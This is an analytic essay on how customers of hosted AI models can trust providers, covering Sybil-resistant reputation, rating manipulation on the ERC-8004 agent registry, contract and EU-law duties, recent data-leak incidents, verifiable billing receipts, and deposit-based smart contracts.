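*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric method of calculating reputation can resist Sybil attacks. A method is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. An attacker can copy the entire network, ratings included, under false names. The copy of the most respected member then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the original, so it must get the same score. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, adds that the result holds even if the attacker can create only one extra name.

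Methods that calculate reputation from one observer's point of view can do better, because the attacker cannot copy that observer's experience. One such method, maximum flow, treats trust like water in pipes. If a customer trusts Bob with 5 units and Bob trusts provider X with 2, at most 2 units can reach X. X can create 1,000 names that praise one another, but all their trust has to come through the pipe from Bob to X, so none of them scores more than 2.

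X can still benefit in other ways. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that each of the 1,000 names may score 2. If customers give each name a little work because of its score, X receives far more work in total than its honest work earned.

X may also be able to overtake a competitor by lowering the competitor's score. Suppose a customer trusts X with 3 units and a rival with 2, and X trusts the rival with 3. The rival scores 5, with 2 units directly from the customer and 3 through X. If X withdraws its rating, the rival drops to 2, below X's score of 3. Loiseau therefore classes maximum flow as safe for scores but not for rankings. Stannat and colleagues describe it as safe for both, but this example supports Loiseau. PathRank, which scores each member by the shortest chain of trust from the observer, protects both scores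 and rankings.

The drawback of this resistance is that each customer gets its own scores, so there is no single rating to publish, and a customer who knows nobody gets no scores at all. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls full personalisation necessary for resisting Sybils. False customers also cannot vote in test results such as Moonshot AI's, because one identifiable company produces them, but a provider that fails can still try again under a new name.

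### Ratings on a public registry

Developers have recently built a large open rating system without these protections. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for registering AI agents (programs that buy and sell services on their own) on Ethereum and similar blockchains. The standard's Identity Registry lists agents, its Reputation Registry stores feedback about them, and its Validation Registry lets an agent request independent verification of its work.

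The registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. In *ERC-8004*, RNWY, a company that offers an additional trust service for the same agents, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.1*, the manual for a software kit, lists deployments on 30 networks. These numbers are weak evidence of actual use, because the registry does not distinguish a working agent from a reserved name. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, find that decentralised infrastructure in general has no real adoption in mainstream AI yet.

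*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains and found widespread Sybil-style manipulation on all three. The only rule the registry enforces is that owners may not rate their own agents, and an owner can get around it by opening a second wallet. The built-in summary is a plain average, so repeated ratings from one wallet all count. A false rating costs $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum.

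At these prices, manipulating ratings costs almost nothing. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 can raise its average to 90 with ten false ratings of 100, which cost less than 3 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum. According to *AgentValve* (2026), a single top rating lifts the typical rated agent above 90 on every blockchain measured, and few ratings include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent.

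*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends weighting scores by the number of different reviewers who supply evidence. Proof of payment would be weak evidence, because a provider that buys from itself gets its money back and loses only the transaction fee. *AgentValve* proposes a flow-based limit, like the one in the example with Bob. With this limit, an attacker can create any number of names without increasing the trust that honest agents extend to its part of the network. A program that pays automatically whenever a global score is high enough has no such limit on its losses.

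### What can take the place of a name

Reputation becomes useful again if a second name is expensive or impossible to get. Networks can achieve this in several ways, which differ in how much they reduce privacy and openness.

| Substitute | What a second name requires | Cost to privacy | Who may be excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee or deposit | Another payment | Little, if the provider can pay anonymously | Providers with little money |
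| Key tied to a chip | Another chip | All work done on the chip is linked | Owners of unsupported hardware |
| Vetted legal identity | A new company or false papers | Someone records the provider's real name | People who cannot or will not identify themselves |
| Once-only pseudonym | Another person's identity | The issuer knows who applied, but not which pseudonym they use | The same people |

An **entry fee** charges newcomers openly, whereas dues do so indirectly, and it wastes less if the money goes to other members. But a fee that deters one provider from cheating may ruin another. Friedman and Resnick imagine a rich player who values money at a hundredth of what a poor one does. In their game a cheat gains 1, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich player, while a poor player who stays for ten rounds can expect to earn only 10. A deposit refunded for good behaviour is easier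 on honest newcomers, but somebody has to decide when a provider has forfeited it.

A **chip-based identity** uses the secret attestation key that the maker puts into a processor. The network registers one name per key and refuses keys with a bad record. Douceur noted that such schemes also depend on a trusted authority, the company that issues the keys. A ban costs the provider only what it loses by replacing the chip. If a new chip costs $30,000 and the provider can sell the banned one for $25,000, the new name costs $5,000. In the example at the start of this section, that deters gains of only about $250. A provider that rents its machines can return on a different one within the hour, and the next tenant of the old machine inherits the bad record. A provider that can extract keys, as Chuang and colleagues did, could keep a chip's name after reselling the chip.

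A provider has the most to lose when it operates under a **vetted legal identity**, because its record follows it from one network to the next. The vetting has to cover the people behind a company, since new companies are cheap to set up in many places.

Friedman and Resnick's **once-only pseudonym** tries to keep this accountability without revealing the provider's name to customers or to the network. An intermediary issues each person a single certificate for a given market, using a technique called a blind signature:

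1. The provider creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, whose public half will be its pseudonym.
2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request under its real identity and sends both to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has never had a certificate for this market, then signs the disguised key without being able to read it.
4. The provider removes the random factor. The signature remains valid for the original key, and the provider can show it to customers.

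The intermediary knows who has a certificate but not which pseudonym belongs to whom. It could guess by watching which pseudonym appears soon after a request, so providers should wait a random time before using theirs. Ordinary names can remain available, but customers have reason to distrust anyone who uses one. In the model, this scheme restores nearly full cooperation without requiring dues or excluding the poor.

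The scheme still requires an intermediary that can recognise when the same person applies twice, and a cheater might pay strangers to apply on its behalf. The pseudonym also protects a dishonest provider from lawsuits, because even the intermediary cannot tell customers whom to sue.

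## What can a contract require, and what happens when it is broken?

A customer that knows who its provider is can write its expectations into a contract and sue if the provider breaks it. A court can then make the provider pay, even if the provider does not care about its reputation. But the customer must prove that the provider broke a duty precise enough for the court to enforce, and large providers' standard terms contain few such duties.

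### Duties a customer can write down

A provider that promises only to serve "Llama 3 70B" could argue that a 4-bit quantized copy satisfies the contract. A useful clause specifies something an outsider can check.

| Duty | What the contract should specify | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, precision, serving settings, notice before any change | Attestation, recomputation, agreed tests |
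| Fine-tuning | Hashes of the base model and data, number of passes, random seed | Stored training records |
| Retention | Which copies count, including test samples, security logs and backups | Inspection, planted secrets |
| Subcontractors | Names, locations and a right to object to new ones | Subcontracts, tests of the route |
| Logs | Model version, token counts and route for each request | Signed receipts |
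| Audits | Who may inspect, how often and who pays; permission for unannounced tests | The auditor's report |
| Incidents | A deadline that starts when the provider first suspects a breach | Dated notices |

Detailed logs that contain prompts conflict with a promise to keep no data. The provider can instead hash each prompt together with a random value and log the result. The random value prevents anyone from identifying a short prompt by guessing. A customer that keeps the prompt and the random value can later show what it sent.

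If the evidence is statistical, the contract also has to define what counts as a failure. An honest provider fails the equality test described earlier about one time in twenty. If it is tested once a month, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. If a penalty requires a second failure in an immediate retest, its chance of being penalized that year is 3%. But a test that catches an 8-bit copy 20% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 4% of the time.

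### What standard terms promise

Most customers accept a provider's standard terms, which promise far less. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplied them "as is". In its commercial terms of 2025, Anthropic ruled out training on customers' content but disclaimed warranties for the service. Amazon also disclaimed general warranties in its AWS customer agreement. All three companies limited their liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

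Service credits are discounts on the bill when a service is unavailable. AWS has offered a credit of 10% of the monthly charge for Bedrock, its hosted-model service, when availability falls below 99.9%, with larger credits for longer outages. These credits don't cover model substitution, because a request answered by a cheaper model still counts as a success.

A liability cap also limits deterrence. Suppose a provider saves 20% of a customer's fees by serving a cheaper model for a year. It gains 2.4 months' fees, and the customer can recover at most 12 months' fees. The threat of a lawsuit deters this only if the customer has at least a 20% chance of discovering the substitution and recovering the full amount. After a leak, the cap mainly leaves the victim undercompensated. A customer that pays $5,000 a month can recover at most $60,000, even if the leaked business plan was worth millions.

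Some legal systems do not let a liability cap protect deliberate wrongdoing. Under the German Civil Code, for example, the parties cannot agree in advance to exclude a party's liability for its own intentional breaches. But the customer would have to prove intent, which is difficult because a setting chosen by mistake can produce the same answers as fraud.

The parties can also agree on a fixed sum for each breach, so that the customer does not have to prove how much a slightly worse model cost it. However, in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that English courts will not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. If a customer catches one breach in 20, the sum must be 20 times what the provider gains from each breach to deter cheating, and the provider could challenge a sum that large as disproportionate.

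### Duties that EU law adds

For personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prescribes much of the contract. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that sends patient records to a hosted model is normally the controller, and the host is its processor. Under Article 28, their contract must oblige the processor to:

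- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions,
- keep it secure and confidential,
- delete or return it when the service ends, as the controller chooses, and
- supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections.

The processor may not hire another processor without the controller's written permission. If the permission is general, the processor must announce changes of subcontractor so that the controller can object. It must impose the same data protection duties on its subcontractor and remains fully liable to the controller for the subcontractor's failures. A processor that starts deciding for itself what to do with the data counts as a controller for that use, with all of a controller's duties. Breaches of Article 28 can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People whose data the provider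 mishandled can claim compensation, and a liability cap in a contract they never signed does not bind them.

Financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 30 requires every contract for computing services to state where the provider processes data and whether it may subcontract important functions. When the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set precise performance targets and give the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. An ordinary API customer would probably not get an inspection. The parties may agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the provider's other customers. The contract must also give the firm a transition period to move to another supplier.

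The EU's AI Act regulates suppliers mainly through documentation. Under Article 53, makers of general-purpose models must explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, with exceptions for many open models. Article 25 requires a company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, which include this duty.

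Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on the duties of its maker. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight and token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needed about 7 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold. Even above the threshold, the duties cover only the modification. None of these rules requires a host to prove which model answered a particular request.

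### Notion and Fireworks

Three cases that became public in November 2026 show how such promises work. Notion, which makes note and document software, used the hosting company Fireworks AI to run open models and to classify chats for Insights. This feature shows companies how their staff use AI. Intruders took some of these chats from Fireworks. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, and quotes Notion's help page: "we learned that data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used".

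Fireworks detected misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber learned of its own exposure on 9 October and Notion on 2 November. An intruder had used the stolen credentials to read Uber drivers' data on 7 October, and Uber cut its connections to Fireworks after finding out. Notion's delay may be shorter than it looks, because a second attack reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, and the public statements do not establish that one intrusion caused all the customers' losses.

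According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported on 2 November that a small dataset had been stolen, which turned out to contain only synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customer data. It confirmed the final dataset on 8 November, and Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. Less than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected, and most of the chats had no label showing who wrote them.

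Notion stopped serving open models through Fireworks and disabled Insights. KIberblick reports that Notion also announced an audit of its critical suppliers. Notion's statement doesn't mention a refund or damages. The visible penalty for Fireworks was losing at least part of Notion's business, which resulted from Notion's right to leave rather than a court ruling.

Public evidence does not show how large the breach of contract was. According to KIberblick's summary, Fireworks' update does not mention Notion and describes inference as unaffected and free of data retention by default. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies disagree about the facts or about which services the promise covered. Notion's zero-retention promise to its enterprise customers was narrower than the one Fireworks had made to Notion. It covered requests to model providers, but not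 features such as Insights, which require Notion to store chats. A Notion customer could therefore lose data that Fireworks had promised not to keep and still have no claim against Notion under the zero-retention promise.

### Together and MiniMax

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of the prompt leak described earlier. According to Faisal, Together had collected samples of requests to three models while testing software and stored them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents accidentally published a credential for the repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Together says it was authorised to collect them. If the customers' contracts permitted this, keeping the samples did not breach those contracts, though failing to protect them may have. A customer that wants no copies kept therefore needs a contract that explicitly forbids keeping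 test samples.

The MiniMax case described earlier depends on whether the links that its security monitoring saved from zero-retention requests were part of the prompts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that MiniMax's notice of 24 November described the saved data as only links and IP addresses. The same article defines zero retention as not "routinely" storing prompts and answers after processing. A provider could argue that a security log is not routine storage or that a link is not a prompt. The customer has the better argument, because a private link can give access to a whole document, but a contract that bans keeping "any part of a prompt, for any purpose" avoids the dispute.

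MiniMax responded with the technical fixes described earlier. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a more serious allegation reported by Reuters, that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems had exposed confidential data to unidentified parties. MiniMax reported no sign of this in the requests it had checked.

Kang cites the Fireworks and MiniMax cases as evidence that a contractual commitment is not enough. The cases support this conclusion, but the contracts still had some value because Notion could compare what happened with a specific promise. The clearest commercial sanction outside these contracts was OpenRouter's withdrawal of zero-retention labels.

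### Proving who broke the promise

A customer that sues normally has to prove the breach, but the provider holds most of the records. The contract can reduce this imbalance by requiring the provider to keep certain evidence and by treating missing evidence as a breach. Attestation can supply some of this evidence, within the limits described earlier.

Planted secrets can sometimes show where a theft took place. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest of the three break-ins, Dragos had sent each stolen key in exactly one request to one provider. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the copying must have happened where requests first arrived, not on the machines that run the models.

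Other bait showed that prompts were kept for weeks. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened the link on six devices within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, which is good evidence that whoever posted it got the rest from a stored copy of the prompt. To win damages, a customer would still have to trace the copy to a particular company and prove its own losses.

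Subcontractors make that connection harder. A customer usually has a contract only with the first company, but every company along the route can read the prompt. The Hacker News describes a router that secretly forwarded some of its traffic to a resale marketplace, where a seller tried to use one of the planted keys. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that it could not identify. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks' second incident began at a cloud company that hosted its development machines.

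A customer therefore needs the first company to accept liability for every company further down the chain, as Article 28 requires for personal data. The first company must also be solvent. A small router that accepts full liability for 80 providers may be unable to pay after a large leak.

Choosing a domestic host does not always keep the work in the country. The Hacker News reports that when Dragos sent prompts to US companies that resell an unnamed Chinese laboratory's models, the laboratory's systems opened links in those prompts too. Foreign law may not help in such cases. China's rules for generative AI services forbid providers to unlawfully retain records that can identify users, but the rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China.

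Even if a customer wins in its home court, a foreign court may not recognise the judgment. An arbitration clause improves the chances of enforcement, because more than 170 states, including China and the United States, have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards. The customer still has to pay for the arbitration and find assets to seize. Neither litigation nor arbitration is worthwhile for a dispute over a few hundred dollars of inference, so the customer needs payment terms that make cheating unprofitable.

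### Why charging per token rewards overreporting

A provider that counts its own tokens can overbill by reporting that it split the text into more tokens than it did, as in the "Damascus" example from the first section. Artola Velasco and colleagues also considered requiring the provider to reveal the model's token probabilities. This requirement makes it hard to find the longest plausible split, but they found a fast method that a provider could still use to overcharge customers without raising suspicion.

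Their solution follows from one requirement, that every division of the same text must cost the same. One possible division treats each character as a token. The price of any longer token must therefore equal the combined price of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the charge for a text is

price = *r* × number of characters,

where *r* is the price per character.

If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and tokens average four characters, the equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so at the per-character price a million copies of the word cost $20, whether the provider reports two tokens or four for each.

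The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so it earns more on text with long tokens than on text with short ones. Artola Velasco and colleagues show how to set *r* so that the average profit margin stays the same. The provider still gains by making answers longer, and the rule does not cover text that the customer never sees. The Hacker News mentions a seller that secretly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. At $1 per million input tokens, charging for those tokens would bring in $1,000 per million requests.

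### Receipts for every call

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes TokenProv, a system of verifiable billing receipts for charges that a customer cannot count. It is designed for AI agents, which may make many model calls for one task and send them through a router.

1. The customer signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models and providers, the pricing rules and the most the task may cost.
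2. The agent software gives each call its own number. When it passes a call to the router, both sign a record of the handover, and the router and the provider do the same.
3. The provider issues a receipt that counts several kinds of tokens separately, including those it processed, reused from memory, generated as hidden reasoning and returned as text.
4. An auditor matches every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt, checks the receipts against the authorisation and recalculates the bill.

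Matching receipts to calls catches a fraud that separate checks would miss. Suppose an agent makes two calls, which cost 3 cents and 1 cent, and the router drops the second receipt and submits the first one twice. Both receipts on the bill carry valid signatures, and they add up correctly to 6 cents, but the customer owes only 4. The auditor sees two receipts for the first call and none for the second.

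A signature shows only what the provider reported, so the provider also has to give evidence that its counts are correct. It can run the metering in a TEE, or commit to its records when it issues the receipt and prove them later if the auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the added delay for the customer from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. With signed receipts alone, five models ran at 94–107% of their normal throughput, and each request needed 54–66 milliseconds of processing outside the model. The auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent submissions in the tests, even though their signatures were valid.

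The guarantees that Du and colleagues prove cover only the evidence that reaches the auditor. If every company involved hides a call, the auditor cannot detect it, but none of them can charge for it with a valid receipt. The receipts also do not show that a call was necessary. An agent that makes ten calls where two would do can produce ten valid receipts, so the customer has to set the spending limit carefully.

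### Paying for tested quality

A provider can report accurate counts and still use a cheaper model. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) examines contracts that instead base payment on the text's score in an automatic quality test. The provider chooses the model in secret, and the customer sees only the score.

Suppose a batch of answers costs the provider $10 with the promised model and $2 with a cheap one. One randomly chosen answer passes the test 90% of the time with the promised model and 50% of the time with the cheap one. The customer pays *t* dollars if the answer passes and nothing if it fails. Using the promised model is at least as profitable when

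0.9*t* − 10 ≥ 0.5*t* − 2,

which gives *t* ≥ $20. The customer then pays $18 on average for work that costs $10. With a fixed payment, the provider would earn $8 more by using the cheap model.

More testing reduces the premium. Suppose the customer tests ten answers and pays only if at least eight pass. The promised model meets that standard 93% of the time and the cheap one about 5.5%. A payment of $9.14 would make the promised model the better choice for the provider, but it would not cover the provider's costs. The customer has to offer about $10.76, which averages $10 after allowing for failed tests, so almost the whole premium disappears.

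In general, the payment has to be at least

*t* ≥ (cost of promised model − cost of cheap model) / (pass rate of promised model − pass rate of cheap model).

The difference between the pass rates for good and cheap work equals 1 minus the sum of two error rates, which are how often good work fails and how often cheap work passes. Finding the cheapest contract is therefore closely related to finding the best statistical test, and Saig and colleagues develop this connection for larger sets of models and scores.

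Customers rarely know a provider's costs, so Saig and colleagues also design contracts that work for a range of costs. If the customer in the example knows only that the promised model costs at most $12 and that the cheap one might cost nothing, it has to offer $13.71 and pays $12.75 on average. In their experiments with language models, not knowing the costs made the contracts only slightly more expensive.

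The method works poorly against light quantisation. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B mentioned earlier scored 0.4 points below the original on the MMLU exam. If the copy saved the provider $1 per batch and the payment depended on one exam question, the customer would have to offer $250 to offset that saving. A customer who cares only about answer quality has little reason to pay for such a test. One who needs the exact model, for example to repeat an experiment, has to check the weights instead.

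Payment by quality also gives the customer a reason to cheat, because the customer pays nothing for work it marks as a failure. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the test program in advance and using a public random number to select which answers to grade. If another language model does the grading, the provider may learn to write answers that model scores highly, so the scores have to match what the customer values.

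Because the customer pays only after the test, it does not need to find or sue a provider that fails. The customer can therefore use providers it doesn't know, but an honest provider has to do the work first and trust that somebody will release the money.

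## Can a deposit and an automatic contract replace a court?

A smart contract is a program that can receive and pay out digital currency. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. The customer pays its fee into the contract in advance and the provider adds a deposit, so neither has to trust the other to release the money. The contract then either pays the provider or automatically confiscates the deposit, which is called slashing. Nobody has to identify the provider or sue it. But a smart contract can replace a court only for breaches that a program can establish, and these do not include some of the most damaging ones.

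### From escrow to slashing

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, described Truebit, an early system for buying computation from strangers through the Ethereum blockchain. Without its additional safeguards, a job runs as follows:

1. The customer posts the job and its deadlines and pays the fee into the contract.
2. The provider pays in its deposit, does the work and posts a hash of the result, so it can no longer change its answer.
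3. A challenge period begins, during which anyone who has also paid a deposit can dispute the result.
4. If nobody does, the contract pays the fee and returns the provider's deposit.
5. If somebody does, the contract decides who is right and slashes the loser. A successful challenger gets at most half of the provider's deposit, so a provider cannot recover its money by challenging itself under another name.

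Each step needs a deadline. Without one, a party that stops responding could lock up everyone's money forever, as Dong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017).

The contract cannot rerun a large model to settle a dispute, because every computer that maintains the blockchain would have to repeat the calculation. It can check a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE's signature, or act as the referee in refereed delegation and recompute one disputed step. Allen and colleagues report that commercial systems already settle disputes about ordinary transactions step by step, but that these systems record every change to memory, which is too slow for AI models. Newer designs such as Verde reduce this work.

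### How large must the deposit be?

Suppose a provider receives a fee *f* for a job that costs *c* to do honestly, and has paid a deposit *S*. Somebody checks a fraction *q* of all jobs, and a check always reveals cheating. An honest provider earns *f* − *c*. One that returns a made-up answer spends nothing, keeps the fee if nobody checks and loses the deposit if somebody does, so it expects (1 − *q*)*f* − *qS*. Honesty pays at least as well when

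*q*(*f* + *S*) ≥ *c*.

With a fee of $3, a cost of $2 and checks on 1% of jobs, the deposit must be at least 2/0.01 − 3 = $197, or about 66 times the fee. Checking 10% of jobs lowers the minimum to $17.

A longer challenge period makes the deposit more expensive. At 5% annual interest, locking up $197 for ten days costs the provider 27 cents, more than a quarter of its $1 profit.

False alarms can make the arrangement unworkable. If a check flags dishonest work with probability *h* and honest work with probability *a*, the condition becomes

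*q*(*h* − *a*)(*f* + *S*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose the check catches 20% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest jobs, as the equality test did with some 8-bit copies. The deposit must then be about $1,330, and false alarms cost an honest provider an average of 67 cents per job. More frequent checks allow a smaller deposit, but the average loss stays the same because false alarms also become more frequent. In this example, honest providers lose money unless the check flags cheats at least three times as often as honest work.

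A provider with many customers would need a lot of cash to back each job with a separate deposit. One deposit can back several jobs, but the provider can lose it only once. The table shows the shared deposit needed if the provider finishes all the jobs before anyone reports the result of a check. Checks are again assumed to be perfect, and the provider also loses the fee for each job that fails a check.

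| Jobs at once | Shared deposit | Deposit per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $197 | $197 |
| 10 | $206 | $20.60 |
| 100 | $311 | $3.11 |
| 1,000 | $1,970 | $1.97 |

Sharing one deposit across many jobs saves a great deal of money because a provider that cheats on many of them is much more likely to get caught. But a $197 deposit that secretly backs 100 jobs is too small, because cheating on all of them would bring in $197 after lost fees and cost only $125 of the deposit on average. A customer therefore needs to know how many other jobs depend on the same deposit. Even a shared deposit large enough to deter cheating may not compensate every victim.

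The formula covers only the gain from saving work. Teutsch and Reitwießner acknowledge that no penalty can deter every attack, because the system has no information about what a false result is worth to somebody outside it. An unlimited penalty would solve this, but *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) notes that the provider would then need an unlimited deposit.

### Why checkers stop checking

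The calculation assumes that somebody checks 1% of the jobs. On an open network, the checkers are strangers who also want to make money. If deposits deter all cheating, a checker never finds any, so it can save money by approving every result without checking it. Once providers realise this, they can cheat safely. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma.

The computers that maintain a blockchain are supposed to check one another's work without pay. One study showed that when checking takes real effort, they have good reason to accept unchecked results. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a breakdown of the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to this behaviour.

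A reward for catching cheats does not remove the dilemma. If a check costs $2 and the reward is $100, checking is worthwhile only if at least 2% of jobs are dishonest. Below that rate checkers stop and cheating rises, while above it they return and cheating falls, so the rate settles at about 2%. Doubling the reward halves this rate, but no reward can bring it to zero. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* proves more generally that if checking costs anything and checkers report only "success" or "fail", no system of payments can make complete honesty by both providers and checkers a stable outcome.

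Truebit addresses this by planting errors for the checkers to find. The provider prepares a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one, and commits to both. A random number, derived from the provider's secret and the next block of the blockchain, then determines which one it must present. In about one job in 1,000, it is the wrong one. Checkers cannot tell in advance which jobs these are, and whoever challenges a planted error wins a jackpot. The provider then reveals its secret to show that the error was planted, and the customer still gets the correct answer.

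Only one job in 1,000 pays a jackpot, so the jackpot has to average at least $2,000 for each checker to make checking a $2 job worthwhile. Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the job. At that price, a customer could instead hire several providers to do the same work.

Large jackpots also attract fraud. If *k* checkers challenge the same planted error, each receives the jackpot divided by 2^(*k* − 1), so a checker gains nothing by posing as several people. But an attacker can submit 100 challenges and reduce the jackpot to almost nothing, which might drive honest checkers away before the attacker submits a false result of its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner recommend that checkers choose jobs at random and ignore these attacks. With an average of five honest checkers per job, about 0.7% of false results would then escape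 them all.

Later designs are meant to avoid the jackpots. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes hiring several providers, each of which must submit a record of its calculation that incorporates its own secret, so that none can copy another's work. For training jobs, *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* plants harmless deviations in the work and pays checkers for each one they find.

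Cheaper checks also help. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a way to check a language model's answer for about 1% of the cost of producing it, and to audit a random sample of the checkers' work. At 2 cents per check, Truebit's average jackpot could fall from $2,000 to $20.

### Paying one provider to betray the other

A customer can also hire two providers and compare their answers, but the providers may agree to give the same wrong answer and both collect the fee without doing the work. Dong and colleagues designed contracts that make this collusion unprofitable.

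In the Prisoner's contract, two providers do the same job and each pays a deposit. If their answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the job, and the honest provider receives the cheater's deposit minus the cost of the dispute. Suppose the fee is $3, the work costs $2, the deposit is $10 and a dispute costs $7. The honest provider would then receive $3 from the cheater's deposit.

| What the providers do | Provider A earns | Provider B earns |
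|---|---|---|
| Both work honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | $3 | $3 |
| A works honestly, B cheats | $4 | −$10 |

If B plans to cheat, A earns more by betraying B than by joining in. B can work this out, so it has reason to stay honest. This holds whenever the deposit exceeds the combined cost of the work and a dispute, which is $9 here.

But the two providers can enforce their agreement with a smart contract of their own. If each locks up another $14 and forfeits it for giving any answer other than the agreed one, betrayal is no longer profitable. The ringleader can also offer the other provider a bribe of $1.

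Dong and colleagues respond with the Traitor's contract, which promises immunity and a reward to the first provider to report the plot. The informer waits until the ringleader has signed their secret agreement, reports it to the customer and then signs it too. It openly submits the agreed wrong answer, which lets it keep its $14 and the bribe, but gives the customer the correct answer under the Traitor's contract. The informer earns $5 in total, compared with $4 for staying loyal, and the ringleader loses $11. The confiscated deposits cover most of the cost, so the customer pays only $3 for a correct answer. A provider that reports an invented plot loses $7. A provider tempted to start a conspiracy therefore has to expect its partner to report it.

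The theorem behind this requires several conditions:

- The providers are separate parties that care only about the money in these contracts. A company that secretly owns both has nobody to betray it, and an outside bribe can outweigh the deposits.
- The customer is honest.
- The job has one reproducible answer that is hard to guess, and it is not urgent.
- A trusted third party can repeat the work.

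The third party acts as a court with a much narrower role. Its existence should be enough to deter cheating, so it would rarely have to act. When Dong and colleagues ran the contracts on Ethereum in 2017, the Prisoner's contract cost $0.65 when there was no dispute. That would consume much of the profit on a $3 job, so the method is better suited to large jobs.

### Rerunning a random sample

Doing every job twice roughly doubles the cost. In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) propose repeating only a small random share of jobs. Both worked at Hyperbolic, a company that sells computing on other people's GPUs. In their protocol, one randomly chosen provider answers the request. With probability *p*, the customer sends the same request to another randomly chosen provider. If the answers match, both providers receive the fee *R*. If they differ, all the providers on the network vote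 on who cheated, and a two-thirds majority can slash the deposit *S*.

Zhang and Wang conclude that honesty is the only stable outcome when

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)),

where *C* is the cost of the job and *r* is the share of the network that the first provider controls. This is the earlier deposit formula with an allowance for collusion. With the $3 fee, $2 cost and $197 deposit, a provider that controls 10% of the network requires repeating 1.1% of the jobs. If it controls 90%, the share rises to 10%.

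Proof of Sampling avoids the usual form of the verifier's dilemma because the second provider has to submit its own answer without seeing the first one, so it cannot simply report "success". *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* nevertheless classes it with methods that still leave a few cheaters. The theorem about checkers that report only success or failure does not settle this disagreement, because checkers in Proof of Sampling report an answer of their own.

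A more serious weakness is the assumption that two providers' answers match only if both are honest or they are colluding. The network uses reproducible arithmetic and gives both providers the same random seed, so two unconnected providers serving the same published 4-bit copy of a model would return identical answers. If most providers did this, an honest one would disagree with them, and the majority could vote to slash its deposit. It could therefore also be stable for every provider to cheat with the same 4-bit copy. Voters would also have to rerun the job to judge it properly, but the protocol specifies no payment for this.

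Zhang and Wang calculated their results and did not test a running network. They assume a deposit of 150 times the cost of a job and a provider that controls 10% of the network, and get a required checking rate of 0.735%. Under similar assumptions, they calculate that fraud would go undetected in 0.98% of requests in a system that relies on voluntary challengers.

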